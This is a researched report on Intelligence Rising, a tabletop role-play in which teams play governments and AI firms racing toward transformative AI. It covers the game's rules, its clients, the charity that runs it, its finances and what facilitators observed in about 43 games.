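# Intelligence Rising: AI strategy role-play sessions for policymakers and government officials

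## How the game works and who runs it

Intelligence Rising is a role-play exercise about competition to build advanced AI. Small teams play the governments of the United States and China and some of the large technology firms. A facilitator runs the session, decides the results of the players' moves, and narrates events. A session usually takes about four hours and covers roughly a decade of imagined history. Technology Strategy Roleplay (TSR), a UK charity, owns the game and offers it to policymakers, company staff, researchers and students.

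Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, say the game is meant to explore plausible AI futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks, meaning harms on the scale of whole societies or of humanity itself. Three of the four authors helped design the game and have run it for years, and their paper (the facilitator study) is the fullest public account of the rules. They describe the game as a tabletop exercise made mainly for education that also helps people explore the future, because players may try almost anything.

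A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based simulation, usually lasting hours, in which people play the decision-makers in a scenario. Wargame designers place it between a decision game and a full-scale wargame. In a decision game, which takes an hour or two, participants read a prompt and say what they would do, but their answers usually don't affect the scenario. A full-scale wargame runs for days, takes months or more to plan and often needs a staff of adjudicators and note-takers. In a tabletop exercise, participants' moves do affect the scenario, but one facilitator can usually judge them all. This makes the format affordable, but it also means that one person's view of the world strongly influences what happens in the game.

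### From free-form role play to a charity

Shahar Avin, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, tried the first version of the game in July 2017 with Michael Page and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the time. It was a role play for three people that "did not end well", according to CSER's web page *Intelligence Rising*. Avin then spent two years reworking the exercise with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher.

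*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, a 2020 conference paper by Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, describes those early games. Players chose their own roles, such as heads of government, technology executives, advocacy groups and the United Nations, and only time and imagination limited their actions. The designers wanted realism without too much caution, so their rule of thumb was that one action in ten should be something the player thought only 10% likely. One Cambridge game, with three players as the presidents of the US, China and the EU, ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a mostly contented population supported by services such as a universal basic income, and a newly built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Insiders in that imagined world were between 25% and 75% confident that the AGI was safe.

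The free-form games were wide-ranging, but their variety made it hard to find patterns across them. Their results also depended heavily on what Avin and colleagues call the facilitator's "world model". In September 2019 a larger group met at FHI for a five-day design sprint and produced the first structured version. It had eight roles in four pairs: a president and a defence chief for each of the two governments, and a chief executive and a head of AI research for each of two firms, Alphabet and Tencent. The designers also decided beforehand how AI research would progress. According to CSER, the fixed rules made sessions more consistent, let a wider range of people participate fully and required less expertise from the facilitator.

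A second sprint followed in February 2020. Because of the pandemic, the team began testing an online version that April. It introduced formal conditions for winning and losing, a simpler map of AI research and a set of predefined harms. In-person games resumed in 2022. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", which reflects newer scholarship on how to govern the most capable AI systems. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded games with the policy tree from their study, so their findings come from 43 games played without it.

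TSR was registered as a charity late in this history, on 7 November 2022, according to the Charity Commission's *Governing document TECHNOLOGY STRATEGY ROLEPLAY*. Its legal purposes are to educate the public, "particularly current and future decision makers", about the impact and governance of transformative technologies through workshops and other training, and to promote research that supports this teaching and publish the useful results. The individual contributors transferred the game's assets and intellectual property to the charity only in 2024. CSER lists five versions of the game for different audiences, including an educational board game and free-form role plays for large groups and for senior decision-makers.

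A documentary film shares the game's name. The British Council's catalogue entry for the film, *Intelligence Rising* (2026), credits its wargame to Marc Warner, whom Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not name as a contributor.

### Teams, resources and the state of the world

Two teams usually play states and two play firms. The firms have included Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent and Baidu. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that they may include OpenAI or DeepSeek, with Google or another company added when there are more players.

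Each team has four resources, which it draws on to carry out its moves. The game's undated introductory slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, set out their uses:

- Soft power shapes public narratives, attracts researchers, influences world events and helps to develop legislation.
- Hard power is for military action against other teams.
- Cyber power is for hacking other teams, or for defence against their attacks.
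- Budget pays for new staff and for strengthening the other powers.

Teams also have AI "talent", which represents their research capacity. They spend it on the technology tree, which maps how AI advances depend on earlier ones. The tree has two lanes. One covers AI that works with language and models of the world, and the other covers reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Each lane has numbered levels, and success at one level unlocks products and capabilities that change a team's scores. On the sample cards for the first language level, General Language Model adds one point of talent, the product Prompt Continuation adds one of budget, and Automated Propaganda adds one of soft power.

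At the fourth and highest level, basic research leads to either AGI or Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). In this game, AGI means an agent that pursues goals. CAIS is the researcher Eric Drexler's term for a broad collection of AI services, each with a bounded task. The designers class both as radically transformative AI (RTAI), with effects on society comparable to those of farming or the steam engine.

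Many AI applications carry a "concern", a predefined harm that players can try to reduce with their actions. Unaddressed concerns and hostile moves between the US and China lower global stability, a score out of 10 for the state of the world that starts at 7. The US team also faces an election every second turn, or every four years of game time. The facilitator rolls a die for the result and takes account of circumstances such as unrest over unemployment, foreign interference and the state of the economy.

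A team wins if one of its four resources stays three points above the next highest for a full turn, or if it safely develops AGI or CAIS. Everyone loses if global stability reaches 0, or if a team develops one of those systems without sufficient safety measures. A safety check, again a roll of the dice, decides whether a deployed RTAI system is safe. If several teams deploy on the last turn, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough for a bad ending. Teams can prepare by researching the safety technologies in the tree, but this takes researchers away from the race. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum, though the risk of a shared loss also gives players a reason to hold back.

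### One turn, step by step

Each turn represents two years and takes about half an hour to play. The plan in the slides is four to six turns, while CSER describes exercises that often span ten to fourteen years. Each turn runs as follows.

1. The teams negotiate. They work out a strategy among themselves and bargain with the others, in private if they wish.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions. These are free-form moves, such as a treaty offer, a hiring campaign or a cyber operation. One may be secret, but at least one must be public. The limit of two forces players to decide what deserves their attention.
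3. Each team assigns all its AI talent to research or to new products and capabilities, openly or in secret.
4. The facilitator resolves everything at once. No team knows what the others have committed to, so nobody can react until the next turn. Uncertain moves go to six-sided dice, on which a 5 or a 6 is a success. The facilitator settles secret moves privately.
5. The facilitator narrates what has happened to the world, and the teams start again from there.

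A single die therefore succeeds one time in three. In the version Avin and colleagues described in 2020, a research project got one die for each unit of talent assigned to it. Combining that rule with the later threshold of 5 or 6, and assuming one success is enough, gives a 33% chance of a breakthrough with one unit of talent, 56% with two and 70% with three.

The following turn is invented, using the published rules and some sample moves from the facilitator study. It is the second turn, and global stability is still 7. The US team has pressed throughout the negotiation for a treaty under which nobody will advance the frontier of AI until the relevant safety research is complete. China, Alphabet and Tencent all agree to sign.

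Then the teams commit their moves. The US uses one action on the treaty and the other on visas for AI researchers. China publicly invests in semiconductor manufacturing. Its second action is a secret cyber operation to get inside Alphabet, monitor its research and copy what it can. Alphabet opens research hubs in Europe and Africa and uses its budget to hire. It also secretly assigns its talent to the General Language Model, in breach of the treaty it has just accepted. Tencent pays for university scholarships, runs a recruitment drive and assigns its researchers to safety.

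The facilitator starts with the treaty and uses an optional rule called a defection check. Each party secretly indicates whether it will comply or try to cheat, and cheating is harder the more effort the parties have put into verification. This treaty has no inspectors, so Alphabet defects easily. It rolls a 6 for research, which gives it the General Language Model and one more point of talent. The Chinese operation needs at least a 5 to succeed and rolls a 5, so the facilitator privately tells the Chinese team what Alphabet is doing. China now knows that the treaty is broken, Alphabet does not know that China knows, and the US team believes that its diplomacy has worked.

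The dice leave several questions for the facilitator to decide. Both secret moves resolved at the same moment, so the facilitator must rule on whether China copied a finished model or only early notes. The facilitator must also decide whether Alphabet noticed the intrusion, and whether the world loses any of its 7 points of stability as a result. Four years of game time have passed, so a US election is due, and the next president may not support the treaty.

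### How much rests on the facilitator

Facilitators make rulings like this every turn, because most decisions in the game are free-form policy actions. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris where the US team blocked all chip exports to China. Gruetzemacher, who was moderating, told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, home to the world's most advanced chip plants. The ruling is plausible, but it depends on a theory of how Beijing would respond, and a facilitator with a different theory could have steered the game differently.

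Facilitators also add events, such as an independent research breakthrough or a shock from a start-up outside the game. They have differed over how to handle the nationalisation of a firm and how to decide whether an advanced system is safe enough, which often determines how the game ends. Their rulings on nationalisation reflect assumptions about politics. When the US team tries to take over a company, the facilitator may demand an extra check to represent opposition in Congress, or a contest of soft power to represent the company's legal challenge. If nationalisation then proves harder for the US team than for the Chinese team, that is partly because of the facilitators' rulings.

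The designers also deliberately made AI advance faster than their own median forecasts. They wanted players to consider that progress might outrun their expectations, and a short timeline keeps the geopolitics recognisable, since nobody can convincingly play the politics of 2050. Avin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they pointed out this bias in every debrief. By 2025 the designers found, to their "chagrin", that the sped-up timetable had been surprisingly accurate. TIME objected more broadly that the game's rules assume very powerful AI will come within a few years and will probably be dangerous, and that if this is wrong, the scenarios have little to do with reality. Gruetzemacher told the magazine that he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense" of how fast things can go wrong. A session can do that without being a good forecast, but the objection matters more when someone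 treats the course of a game as evidence about what governments or companies would really do.

In the debrief of the early free-form games, the facilitator revealed whatever had been hidden, and players could record disagreements with how actions had been chosen or resolved. Avin and colleagues considered this crucial for challenging the facilitator's own biases and gaps in knowledge. Facilitators also compare notes between sessions, which helps them improve but, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge, makes their observations less independent. The three facilitators in their study had all helped to create the game, and existing facilitators recruit new ones through their professional networks.

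### Online and in person

The online game runs mainly on Google Slides and the chat platform Discord. When in-person sessions resumed, players sat in one room but still used laptops or phones to access the digital materials. The facilitators found people more engaged and more creative face to face, because arguments among teammates around a table produced ideas that video calls rarely did. Online players "tend to lose interest or work on emails or something", Gruetzemacher told Axios. Facilitating was also harder online, because one person was trying to keep track of the state of the game world across many simultaneous video calls and private messages. An abbreviated version takes about three hours, but Gruetzemacher told Axios that the team had tried hard to shorten the game and that "it just doesn't work". Gruetzemacher and colleagues pool online and in-person games in their results because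 they judged that the differences did not directly affect the stories that emerged.

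## Records of who has played and where

Intelligence Rising's clients have included AI companies, think tanks, universities and government teams, but the published records name hardly any of them. The evidence is weakest for governments, which appear as a category of client in TSR's annual report, while the companies and think tanks appear in a dated list of games.

The list of games is an appendix to the facilitator study. It covers the 43 games that Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher ran between September 2020 and July 2024, leaving out those with the policy tree. For each game, Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the date, the facilitators, the type of client, the client's location and whether the client paid.

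### The 43 games

| Type of client | Games | Paid | Client's location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think tank or NGO | 7 | 4 | US 4, UK 1, Belgium 1, remote 1 |
| University course | 7 | 7 | UK 7 |
| Non-academic training course | 6 | 4 | UK 2, Belgium 2, remote 2 |
| Student group | 6 | 3 | UK 2, US 1, Singapore 1, remote 2 |
| Conference | 5 | 1 | UK 2, Sweden 2, US 1 |
| AI company | 4 | 2 | UK 2, US 1, remote 1 |
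| Academic group | 3 | 0 | UK 2, remote 1 |
| Insurance company | 2 | 1 | UK 1, France 1 |
| Other | 3 | 0 | UK 2, remote 1 |

In total, 21 games were for clients in the UK, 7 in the US, 3 in Belgium, 2 in Sweden and 1 each in France and Singapore, and 8 were fully remote. The listed countries are a poor guide to where people played, because ten of the games listed with a country date from 2020 and 2021, before in-person play resumed. The Singapore students, for example, presumably played online.

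No client in the list is a government. Officials may still have played, because a think tank or a training course can invite anyone, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not say who the three "other" clients were. In at least 10 games, more than half of the participants worked in AI development or AI governance. In another 15, more than half were training to join those fields, and in 14 more, at least a couple of people were working or training in them. In total, 39 of the 43 games included players with some expertise. "AI governance" could include civil servants, but it could equally mean researchers at charities.

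Most groups had 8 to 12 players, with a range of 4 to 20, but conference games had 20 to 60. These ranges suggest a very rough total of 400 to 750 players across the 43 games, counting repeat players once for each game they played.

All five conference games took place at effective altruism events. The movement aims to do the most good, and many people in it already worry about AI risk. Other groups mostly heard about the game by word of mouth. The designers acknowledge that this kept the players socially clustered, and that players tended to be younger, richer and better educated than the public and to come from Europe and North America. Games with people who already follow AI strategy are weak evidence of how finance ministry officials would play.

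### Sessions for AI companies and think tanks

Eleven games in the list were for AI companies, think tanks or NGOs.

| Date | Client | Location | Facilitators | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | NGO | US | Avin | No |
| May 2021 | AI company | US | Avin, Gruetzemacher | Yes |
| September 2021 | AI company | UK | Avin | No |
| 29 April 2022 | AI company | Remote | Gruetzemacher | Yes |
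| December 2022 | NGO | Remote | Avin | No |
| May 2023 | AI company | UK | Avin, Fox, Gruetzemacher | No |
| 10 July 2023 | Think tank | US | Gruetzemacher | Yes |
| 11 July 2023 | Think tank | US | Gruetzemacher | Yes |
| August 2023 | NGO | US | Fox | Yes |
| December 2023 | NGO | Belgium | Fox | Yes |
| May 2024 | NGO | UK | Fox | No |

The hosts are all anonymous. The two think-tank games in July 2023 were on consecutive days with the same facilitator, so they may have been for one client. CSER says that "leading AI laboratories" and successive cohorts of PhD students in AI have used the game, but it does not name the laboratories. These sources do not show whether the company players were executives with a say over safety policy or curious junior staff.

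The entries also do not include what the players did or learned. Facilitators filled in a form about the course of play after 17 of the 43 games, and wrote a report for the client after about a quarter of them. The published study combines the facilitators' recollections, so a reader cannot match a treaty or cyberattack in a game to a particular group of players, such as the AI company that played in May 2023.

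Accounts of single games come from other sources. TIME described a session in Paris that is not in the list, where the only French client is an insurance company, in December 2020. The writer of a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *agi development role playing game*, played with members of THEA, PISE, EA Delft and other groups, liked the game, and wrote up a version for others. It takes 8 to 20 players and one to three people to run it. Each group receives goals, resources and weaknesses that limit its actions, and an "AI Alignment Community" joins the usual governments and firms. Home-made versions like this can spread the idea of the game without appearing in TSR's records.

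### The government clients

The main evidence that governments have used the game is Technology Strategy Roleplay's *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements*, which covers the period from November 2022 to 5 April 2024. The trustees write that clients "to date" have mainly belonged to five categories:

- teams of professionals in the technology sector;
- government AI policy teams, and government teams that study the future of AI and technology;
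- staff and board members of think tanks and NGOs;
- students and young professionals on advanced degrees or fellowships;
- people at events about AI governance or role play.

The report is good evidence that government teams have played, because a charity's trustees signed it and they had direct knowledge of the charity's clients. But it names no ministry or country and does not give the number of games run for governments. The word "teams" suggests working-level officials rather than ministers, though it does not rule out senior people. The report also does not describe anything officials did differently afterwards, so it cannot support a claim that the game has influenced policy.

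The trustees' statement could be true even though the facilitator study's list of 43 games has no government client. TSR counted 19 recorded games in the reporting period, but the study lists only 14 from the same months, so at least five are missing. Some of these may have used the policy tree, and others may have had different facilitators, since TSR was training new ones. A government session could be among the missing games. It could also have taken place before September 2020, because "to date" need not mean since the charity was founded.

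CSER is more cautious about government use of the game. It says the game is meant to make radically transformative AI feel more plausible, "especially to government and corporate policy teams" and students, but its examples of actual users are the PhD students and the AI laboratories.

In March 2025 Gruetzemacher told Axios that he still hoped to put the game in front of people in Washington, especially members of the Trump administration, to help them see the need for "some sort of coordination or cooperation on algorithmic development". He presented this as a matter of national security. His remark is evidence of what the designers want officials to learn from the game, but it does not document a session.

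### How many people took part

Technology Strategy Roleplay estimates that about 152 people played in the reporting period, in games for 11 clients in the US and the EU. Without a head count, the charity multiplied its 19 recorded games by an assumed average of 8 players, which it calls conservative because a game typically has between 4 and 18. At those extremes, the total would be 76 or 342 players.

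The true figure is probably above 152. The facilitator study lists three conference games in these months, and such games had at least 20 players each. If TSR's 19 games include these three, and the other 16 averaged 8 players, the total is at least 188. However, some people may have played in more than one game, and this total counts them each time.

The number of games is also slightly uncertain. Elsewhere in the report, the trustees mention more than 20 games in the period and about 50 overall. These activities included practice games, in which new facilitators tried out multilingual formats in the UK and the EU, and a game with an academic partner that ran over three sessions and ended with a seminar. Some games therefore had no outside client whose decisions might matter, which may partly explain why there were fewer clients than games. By then TSR had at least eight facilitators, four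 of them still in training.

### The high-stakes games and the film

The sessions most clearly aimed at influential people were a series TSR called "high-stakes games". TSR ran them with a partner it describes only as a leading AI consultancy. The partnership was meant to bring together people from industry, government and civil society in games that simulated real geopolitics. TSR helped design the games and judged the players' moves.

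Two games had taken place by the time of the report, which the trustees approved in June 2024, and TSR had scheduled a third and final one for July 2024. The partnership aimed to involve government, but the report does not list who attended the first two games, so it does not show whether officials took part. The facilitator study has only one entry for July 2024, a paid session for a training course in the UK, which does not appear to be the third game.

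The games were also meant to supply material for a documentary. TSR pledged up to £200,000 to Nice Light Ltd to make a film based on the aims and methods of TSR's role play. It passed on £150,000 in October 2023 and held back the other £50,000 until the project had met further milestones. Three philanthropic organisations had given TSR the money for this purpose. The trustees expected the games to make the story more realistic, and tentatively planned a release by the end of 2024.

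The film described in TSR's report may be the 2026 documentary *Intelligence Rising*, which shares the role-play's name and features a wargame. The connection is likely but not certain, because the report doesn't give the film's title or mention Marc Warner, the wargame's credited creator. If it is the same film, it came out more than a year later than planned.

A film could bring the game's ideas to far more people than the sessions, which reached a few hundred in four years. But people who know that their decisions may shape a documentary have a reason to perform, so how they play in the high-stakes games may be weak evidence of how they would act in office.

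### Income and spending

TSR is a small charity funded mostly by donations. In the 17 months to 5 April 2024 it received £231,685, of which £222,940 was donations and £8,745 came from its charitable activities. It spent £192,548. About £150,000 of both the income and the spending was the film money, which passed through the charity, so it spent about £42,500 on everything else. The accounts are unaudited, but an independent examiner reviewed them and raised no concerns.

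Apart from the film money, the largest gift was £50,000 from an individual in March 2023. TSR also carried over part of an earlier grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported the project before the charity existed. Client fees brought in very little. The facilitator study lists ten paid games in the same period, and if all their fees had gone to TSR, they would have averaged less than £900 each. Facilitators often waived their pay, even for paid games. Low prices make it easier for a public body or a student group to book a session, but they also make a booking only weak evidence of how much the client valued it.

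In the following year, to 5 April 2025, income rose to £306,497 and spending to £220,105, according to the Charity Commission's *Technology Strategy Roleplay*. These totals do not show how much came from clients or how much was spent on games. The Commission's *Financial history* page lists income from government contracts and government grants separately, but marks each "N/A" for both periods. Even a zero would not show whether officials had played, since TSR runs some games free of charge.

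## What facilitators saw players do

The fullest account of how people play Intelligence Rising comes from the people who ran it. Avin facilitated 20 of the 43 games in the facilitator study, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, some of them jointly. All three had helped design the game, and together they oversaw almost 200 hours of play. They wrote the paper with Alexander Saeri, who had facilitated none of the games and led the collection of their observations.

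### How the facilitators pooled their observations

The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game. They used it to describe the early, middle, late and end stages and to rank eleven themes, such as espionage, military threats and competition for researchers. Facilitators completed the form for 17 of the 43 games (40%). For the other 26, the study relies on memory and any report the facilitator had written for the client.

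Saeri gave each facilitator the forms from their own games as a refresher. The facilitators agreed on three questions: what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours recur, and how running the game had changed their own views. Each facilitator listed their answers separately. In a joint session led by Saeri, they then put the answers on virtual sticky notes, grouped them and labelled the groups. The answers about recurring behaviour formed twelve groups.

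Writing separate lists kept the facilitators from influencing one another at the start, although they had already been comparing notes for years. A bigger weakness is that Gruetzemacher and colleagues seldom give counts. They write that something happened "often" or "in quite a few games", so a reader cannot tell whether a pattern appeared in 10 games or 30. They also do not report how many of the three facilitators independently listed each pattern.

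*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of a single AI crisis scenario that the research organisation RAND held with different participants. Dedicated notetakers recorded the discussions, so it is possible to compare how different groups handled the same problem. Games of Intelligence Rising are harder to compare because each took its own course and the main observer was also busy running it.

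| Cluster | Example |
|---|---|
| Espionage and cyberwarfare | China bribes Chinese nationals at Western AI firms to reveal secret research |
| Several winners rather than one | After a public breakthrough, several firms train RTAI on the final turn |
| Races between firms | Firms poach one another's researchers |
| Races are destabilising | China and Tencent launch a cyber operation to halt Alphabet's RTAI research |
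| Blocs form along national lines | The US takes a majority stake in Microsoft's AI division |
| Taiwan comes up often but does not decide games | China blockades the island |
| Cooperation is hard and usually imposed from above | China nationalises Baidu and gains a decisive lead in cyber power |
| Government policy is slow and instability grows | Government players work on misinformation while firms pursue RTAI |
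| Elections disrupt US strategy | A new president abandons the previous one's plans |
| Autonomous weapons cause friction | The US asks a technology firm to build them, and the firm sometimes refuses |
| Players accumulate resources | Tencent recruits researchers through its video games |
| Supply disruptions slow AI but do not stop it | A blockade of chip exports provokes a US response that lowers global stability |

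### Governments fall behind

In most games, a firm develops a new AI product that raises a concern, and by the time the government teams start work on that concern, the firms have moved on. This happens several times in a game. Government players struggle to invent effective regulation, and they use most of their actions to seek national advantage or deal with harms that have already arisen. In the example Gruetzemacher and colleagues give, global stability falls from 7 to 2 or 3 by turn 4. Sometimes a government acts firmly on safety early on and then loses interest.

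The designers built much of this pattern into the game. They made firms race ahead and generate concerns unless governments regulate or plan for what is coming. A government team also has only two policy actions for every two years of game time, whereas a real government can work on hundreds of problems at once. These rules account for part of the fall in stability, but players could have regulated early and mostly did not. This is some evidence of how people behave when they have half an hour to make two years of government decisions, but weaker evidence of how ministries behave.

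The fast pace of progress in the game also puts governments at a disadvantage. The designers answer the complaint that the technology moves too fast by pointing out that this pace proved realistic up to 2024. However, this does not show that real governments would respond as slowly as the players did.

RAND's exercises provide some outside evidence for the pattern. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council during a massive cyberattack that turned out to be the work of AI agents nobody controlled. Smith and colleagues report that participants wanted a detailed response plan in place before such a crisis, and thought the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one. But RAND's scenario also started with a crisis that players had no chance to prevent.

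Elections make it harder for the US team to plan. In the turn before a presidential election, the team may use all its actions to help its own party win. When a Republican replaces a Democrat, the new president usually breaks with the earlier strategy, and other countries can no longer rely on American commitments. Gruetzemacher told Axios in March 2025 that race conditions were "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States" and that this was then happening in the real world.

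The rules schedule these elections, however, and the size of the disruption depends on how players portray the new president. The facilitators noticed that even US citizens were not good at switching from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. They saw the wide range of portrayals as a sign of real uncertainty about what a new administration would do, but it could equally reflect differences in how well players acted the part.

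### Firms promise safety and race anyway

Firms spend much time in negotiations persuading both governments, including the rival power's, that AI safety matters, but then assign most of their researchers to making AI more capable. When all research is public, a race between the firms almost always develops. As RTAI comes within reach, they rush to research the safety technologies they skipped and urge others to do the same, or try to get governments to share the cost. US firms act without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese firms do. Audits might detect this, but teams rarely make them a priority.

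The game's rules make this way of playing tempting. A researcher who works on safety cannot also advance the firm's position in the race, and a firm can keep its research secret. Safety research helps mainly at the end, when someone rolls for the safety of a deployed system. Real firms have customers, regulators and staff who may object much earlier.

Avin and colleagues had seen something similar by 2020. In almost all games, players kept pursuing more advanced AI with all the resources they could spare, even when earlier advances had proved risky or destabilising. This suggests the pattern is durable, but it is not independent confirmation, because the same designers observed it in an earlier version of the same game.

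The choice of firms is a further weakness. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the teams represented large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, while start-ups came to lead the field. They picked Microsoft mainly because it invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and they brought in other start-ups only as outside shocks. They defend the small number of teams by noting that in the early free-form games, teams that neither did advanced AI research nor had the power to govern it had little effect on the outcome. That justifies leaving out an advocacy group, but not a start-up with some of the best models in the world. A young company that depends on outside investors might treat safety better or worse than Alphabet does, and these games cannot show which.

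### Theft, blocs and attacks on the leader

Theft of research secrets or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, was one of the most common events in the games. Early on, teams mostly used cyber power to spy and to sabotage research. Late in the game, surprisingly often, one bloc led in AI research while the other led in cyber power. The bloc with the better hackers could then steal the AI leader's work, sometimes even after that leader's government and firms had pooled their defences. Players who had neglected security could learn only at the very end that a rival had everything they had built.

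Players form the blocs without being told to. Facilitators introduce the Chinese government and the Chinese firm as separate teams, but their players spend most turns around the same table, planning together. The US government has to bargain with its firms, often by offering favourable regulation. In most games, states compete through their companies by funding them or buying their services. In a large minority, states compete directly, which often requires them to nationalise a firm or partner with it.

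In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from deploying RTAI. The attacker saw the leader's RTAI as a threat to its survival, or feared living permanently under the leader's values. Some of these games involved open military conflict, and a few involved nuclear weapons. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, war never led to a better outcome. It destroyed data centres, led to the loss of researchers and safety work, and gave the survivors a reason to rush.

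A player risks very little by attacking in the last half hour of a game, because the team is about to lose and no one has to live with the retaliation. Real leaders would have far more to fear from a war, so the games probably overstate how readily a state would start one. They are more useful for showing why a state might consider war, because players worked out that motive for themselves.

The facilitators also report that China behaved "relatively rationally and consistently" in the game and was usually more responsible and predictable than the United States. Players portrayed it as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States. But most players came from Europe and the United States, and many were more comfortable in Western roles. The facilitators doubt that a confident portrayal is necessarily accurate. The pattern therefore mainly shows how Westerners interested in AI imagine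 the Chinese government. The rules also encourage steady play by China, which faces no elections and can take over its firms more easily.

### Computing power and Taiwan

In most games, teams fought over compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI. In about a third of the most recent games, compute was the leading factor in China's actions toward Taiwan. The Chinese military invaded and seized the factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips. This significantly set back American and other Western firms, and sometimes helped China if it could restart production.

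Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not define "most recent", so the one-third figure could represent anything from a few games to about a dozen. It also depends on facilitators' judgements, such as the ruling on chip exports in the Paris session. The facilitators assumed that TSMC's new plant in Arizona would open in 2026 or 2027. By the time they wrote the paper, they expected it to open in 2028, which would make losing Taiwan more damaging than it was in their games. Even so, they concluded that fights over Taiwan were important but did not usually decide the game, because losing chips slowed AI progress but did not stop it.

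### No team delayed deployment

In almost all games, facilitators explicitly asked the team that was ready to deploy RTAI whether it wanted to go ahead or wait. No team chose to delay because of imminent safety concerns. Many players already knew about the dangers of advanced AI, and those playing firms had often spent the session telling everyone else how important safety was.

This is the study's most important observation about behaviour. It is more reliable than most of the others because facilitators would remember a team that stopped at the last moment, even if they misjudged how often firms cheated over four years of games. The players' backgrounds also strengthen it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that the expertise in 39 of the 43 games made the players' actions more realistic. People who study AI risk should also be more willing to wait than the average executive, yet none of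 them waited.

The number of teams that faced the decision is unknown. Some games ended before anyone developed RTAI, for example because one side had gained a decisive advantage in cyber power. The rules also discourage waiting. A team wins by deploying a safe system, and on the final turn it has no later turn to finish its safety research.

Waiting may not prevent a disaster, because other teams can still deploy. Suppose two teams each have a system with a 50% chance of being safe. If both deploy, the chance of a good ending is 25%. If one holds back, the chance rises to 50%, but the cautious team has given up its own chance to win and still faces a 50% chance of catastrophe. Players may also want to see how the story ends. The games are good evidence that competition can overcome the caution of well-informed players, but much weaker evidence of what a company's board would do with months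 to decide and its members' own lives at stake.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us". Both companies were at least promising restraint, which no team in the sessions showed once it was ready to deploy, though some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

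### What went with better outcomes

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow RTAI or develop it jointly, and usually at least one party with substantial research capacity broke it. Many governments began serious negotiations only in the endgame, when they had too little time to find terms that suited both sides. The rules also affect this result, because the optional defection check reminds every player that they can cheat. Real governments don't need the reminder, but they may also worry about their reputations over a longer period than players do in an afternoon session.

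The better endings almost always involved coordination between states. Players shared research findings, worked together on safety or agreed on common regulation. Their prospects were best when they recognised the problem early, built trust over years of game time and eventually signed agreements with rigorous verification. Avin and colleagues reported in 2020 that cooperation on safety was often necessary for everyone to do well. Cooperation was easier when it began early, or when players saw a common threat, such as an unsafe system close to completion.

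Verification helps players partly because the game's defection check rewards it. The case for early coordination depends less on any single rule. However, the facilitators do not report how many games ended well with and without early coordination, and groups that cooperated early may have been more trusting or more skilful to begin with.

Pausing AI development before anyone reached AGI or CAIS also helped. Players did this in some games, and it often prevented a catastrophe by giving them time to check that their systems were safe. This is compatible with the finding that no team delayed deployment, because these players paused before anyone had a finished system to give up. If that difference matters outside the game, the time to agree on a pause is well before any company is ready to deploy. The facilitators concede that such caution was "perhaps less realistic" than the rest of the play.

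In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety, sometimes from conviction and sometimes, the facilitators suspected, to gain soft power. These teams often steered the game towards safer deployment, but neither they nor a treaty could guarantee a good ending. Even when all parties kept an agreement to wait until they could verify with very high confidence that RTAI was safe, the ending typically still depended on a dice roll.

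## What players and facilitators say they learned

Almost everything known about what Intelligence Rising teaches comes from the people who run it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe several changes they noticed in players, but caution that these are impressions from conversations with players during and right after games. A few players have written about their experience, and the facilitators have described how running the game changed their own views.

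### Changes that facilitators noticed in players

The facilitators came to think that a game could greatly change people's beliefs, which they had not expected at first. Players began to treat enormous change from AI as a real possibility. The game gave them a concrete path from the present to a very different world and let them discuss ideas that might seem too speculative at work. The facilitators think this often works better than abstract discussion, but they report no comparison of the two.

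Players also grew humbler about planning. They usually arrived fairly confident about how AI would progress, saw other teams ruin their strategies, and left with a better sense of how uncertain the future is. They learned to take cybersecurity and computing power more seriously. Players who ran Tencent or the Chinese government also had to work out what that actor wanted and what held it back. The facilitators believe this made players less inclined to accept simple stories about who leads AI development and why, although they doubt that confident portrayals of a rival are always accurate.

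In the first couple of turns, players tended to worry about data privacy, disinformation and algorithmic bias, especially in games played before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Later they usually turned to catastrophic risks. But the rules could produce this shift without changing anyone's mind, because the dangers in the game grow as the technology advances. Someone would have to ask players again weeks later to find out whether their worries had really changed.

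Many players' views were also unlikely to change much. Most games included people with some expertise, and over the four years the facilitators saw players arrive knowing more about AI risk. A trade official new to the subject might change their views more, or might reject the premise.

### The evaluation that has not appeared

In the 2024 preprint of their paper, Gruetzemacher and colleagues list a forthcoming evaluation by Lara Mani, Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher. It does not seem to have come out by December 2026, and no controlled or follow-up study of the game's players appears to be public.

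The plans for evaluating the game are known only in outline. CSER describes surveys before and after the game, observation during play and assessments by the facilitator, and says publications will follow "shortly". The trustees of Technology Strategy Roleplay wrote in June 2024 that a paper in preparation would examine how well the game communicates global catastrophic risks from AI and how it affects players' attitudes, knowledge and behaviour.

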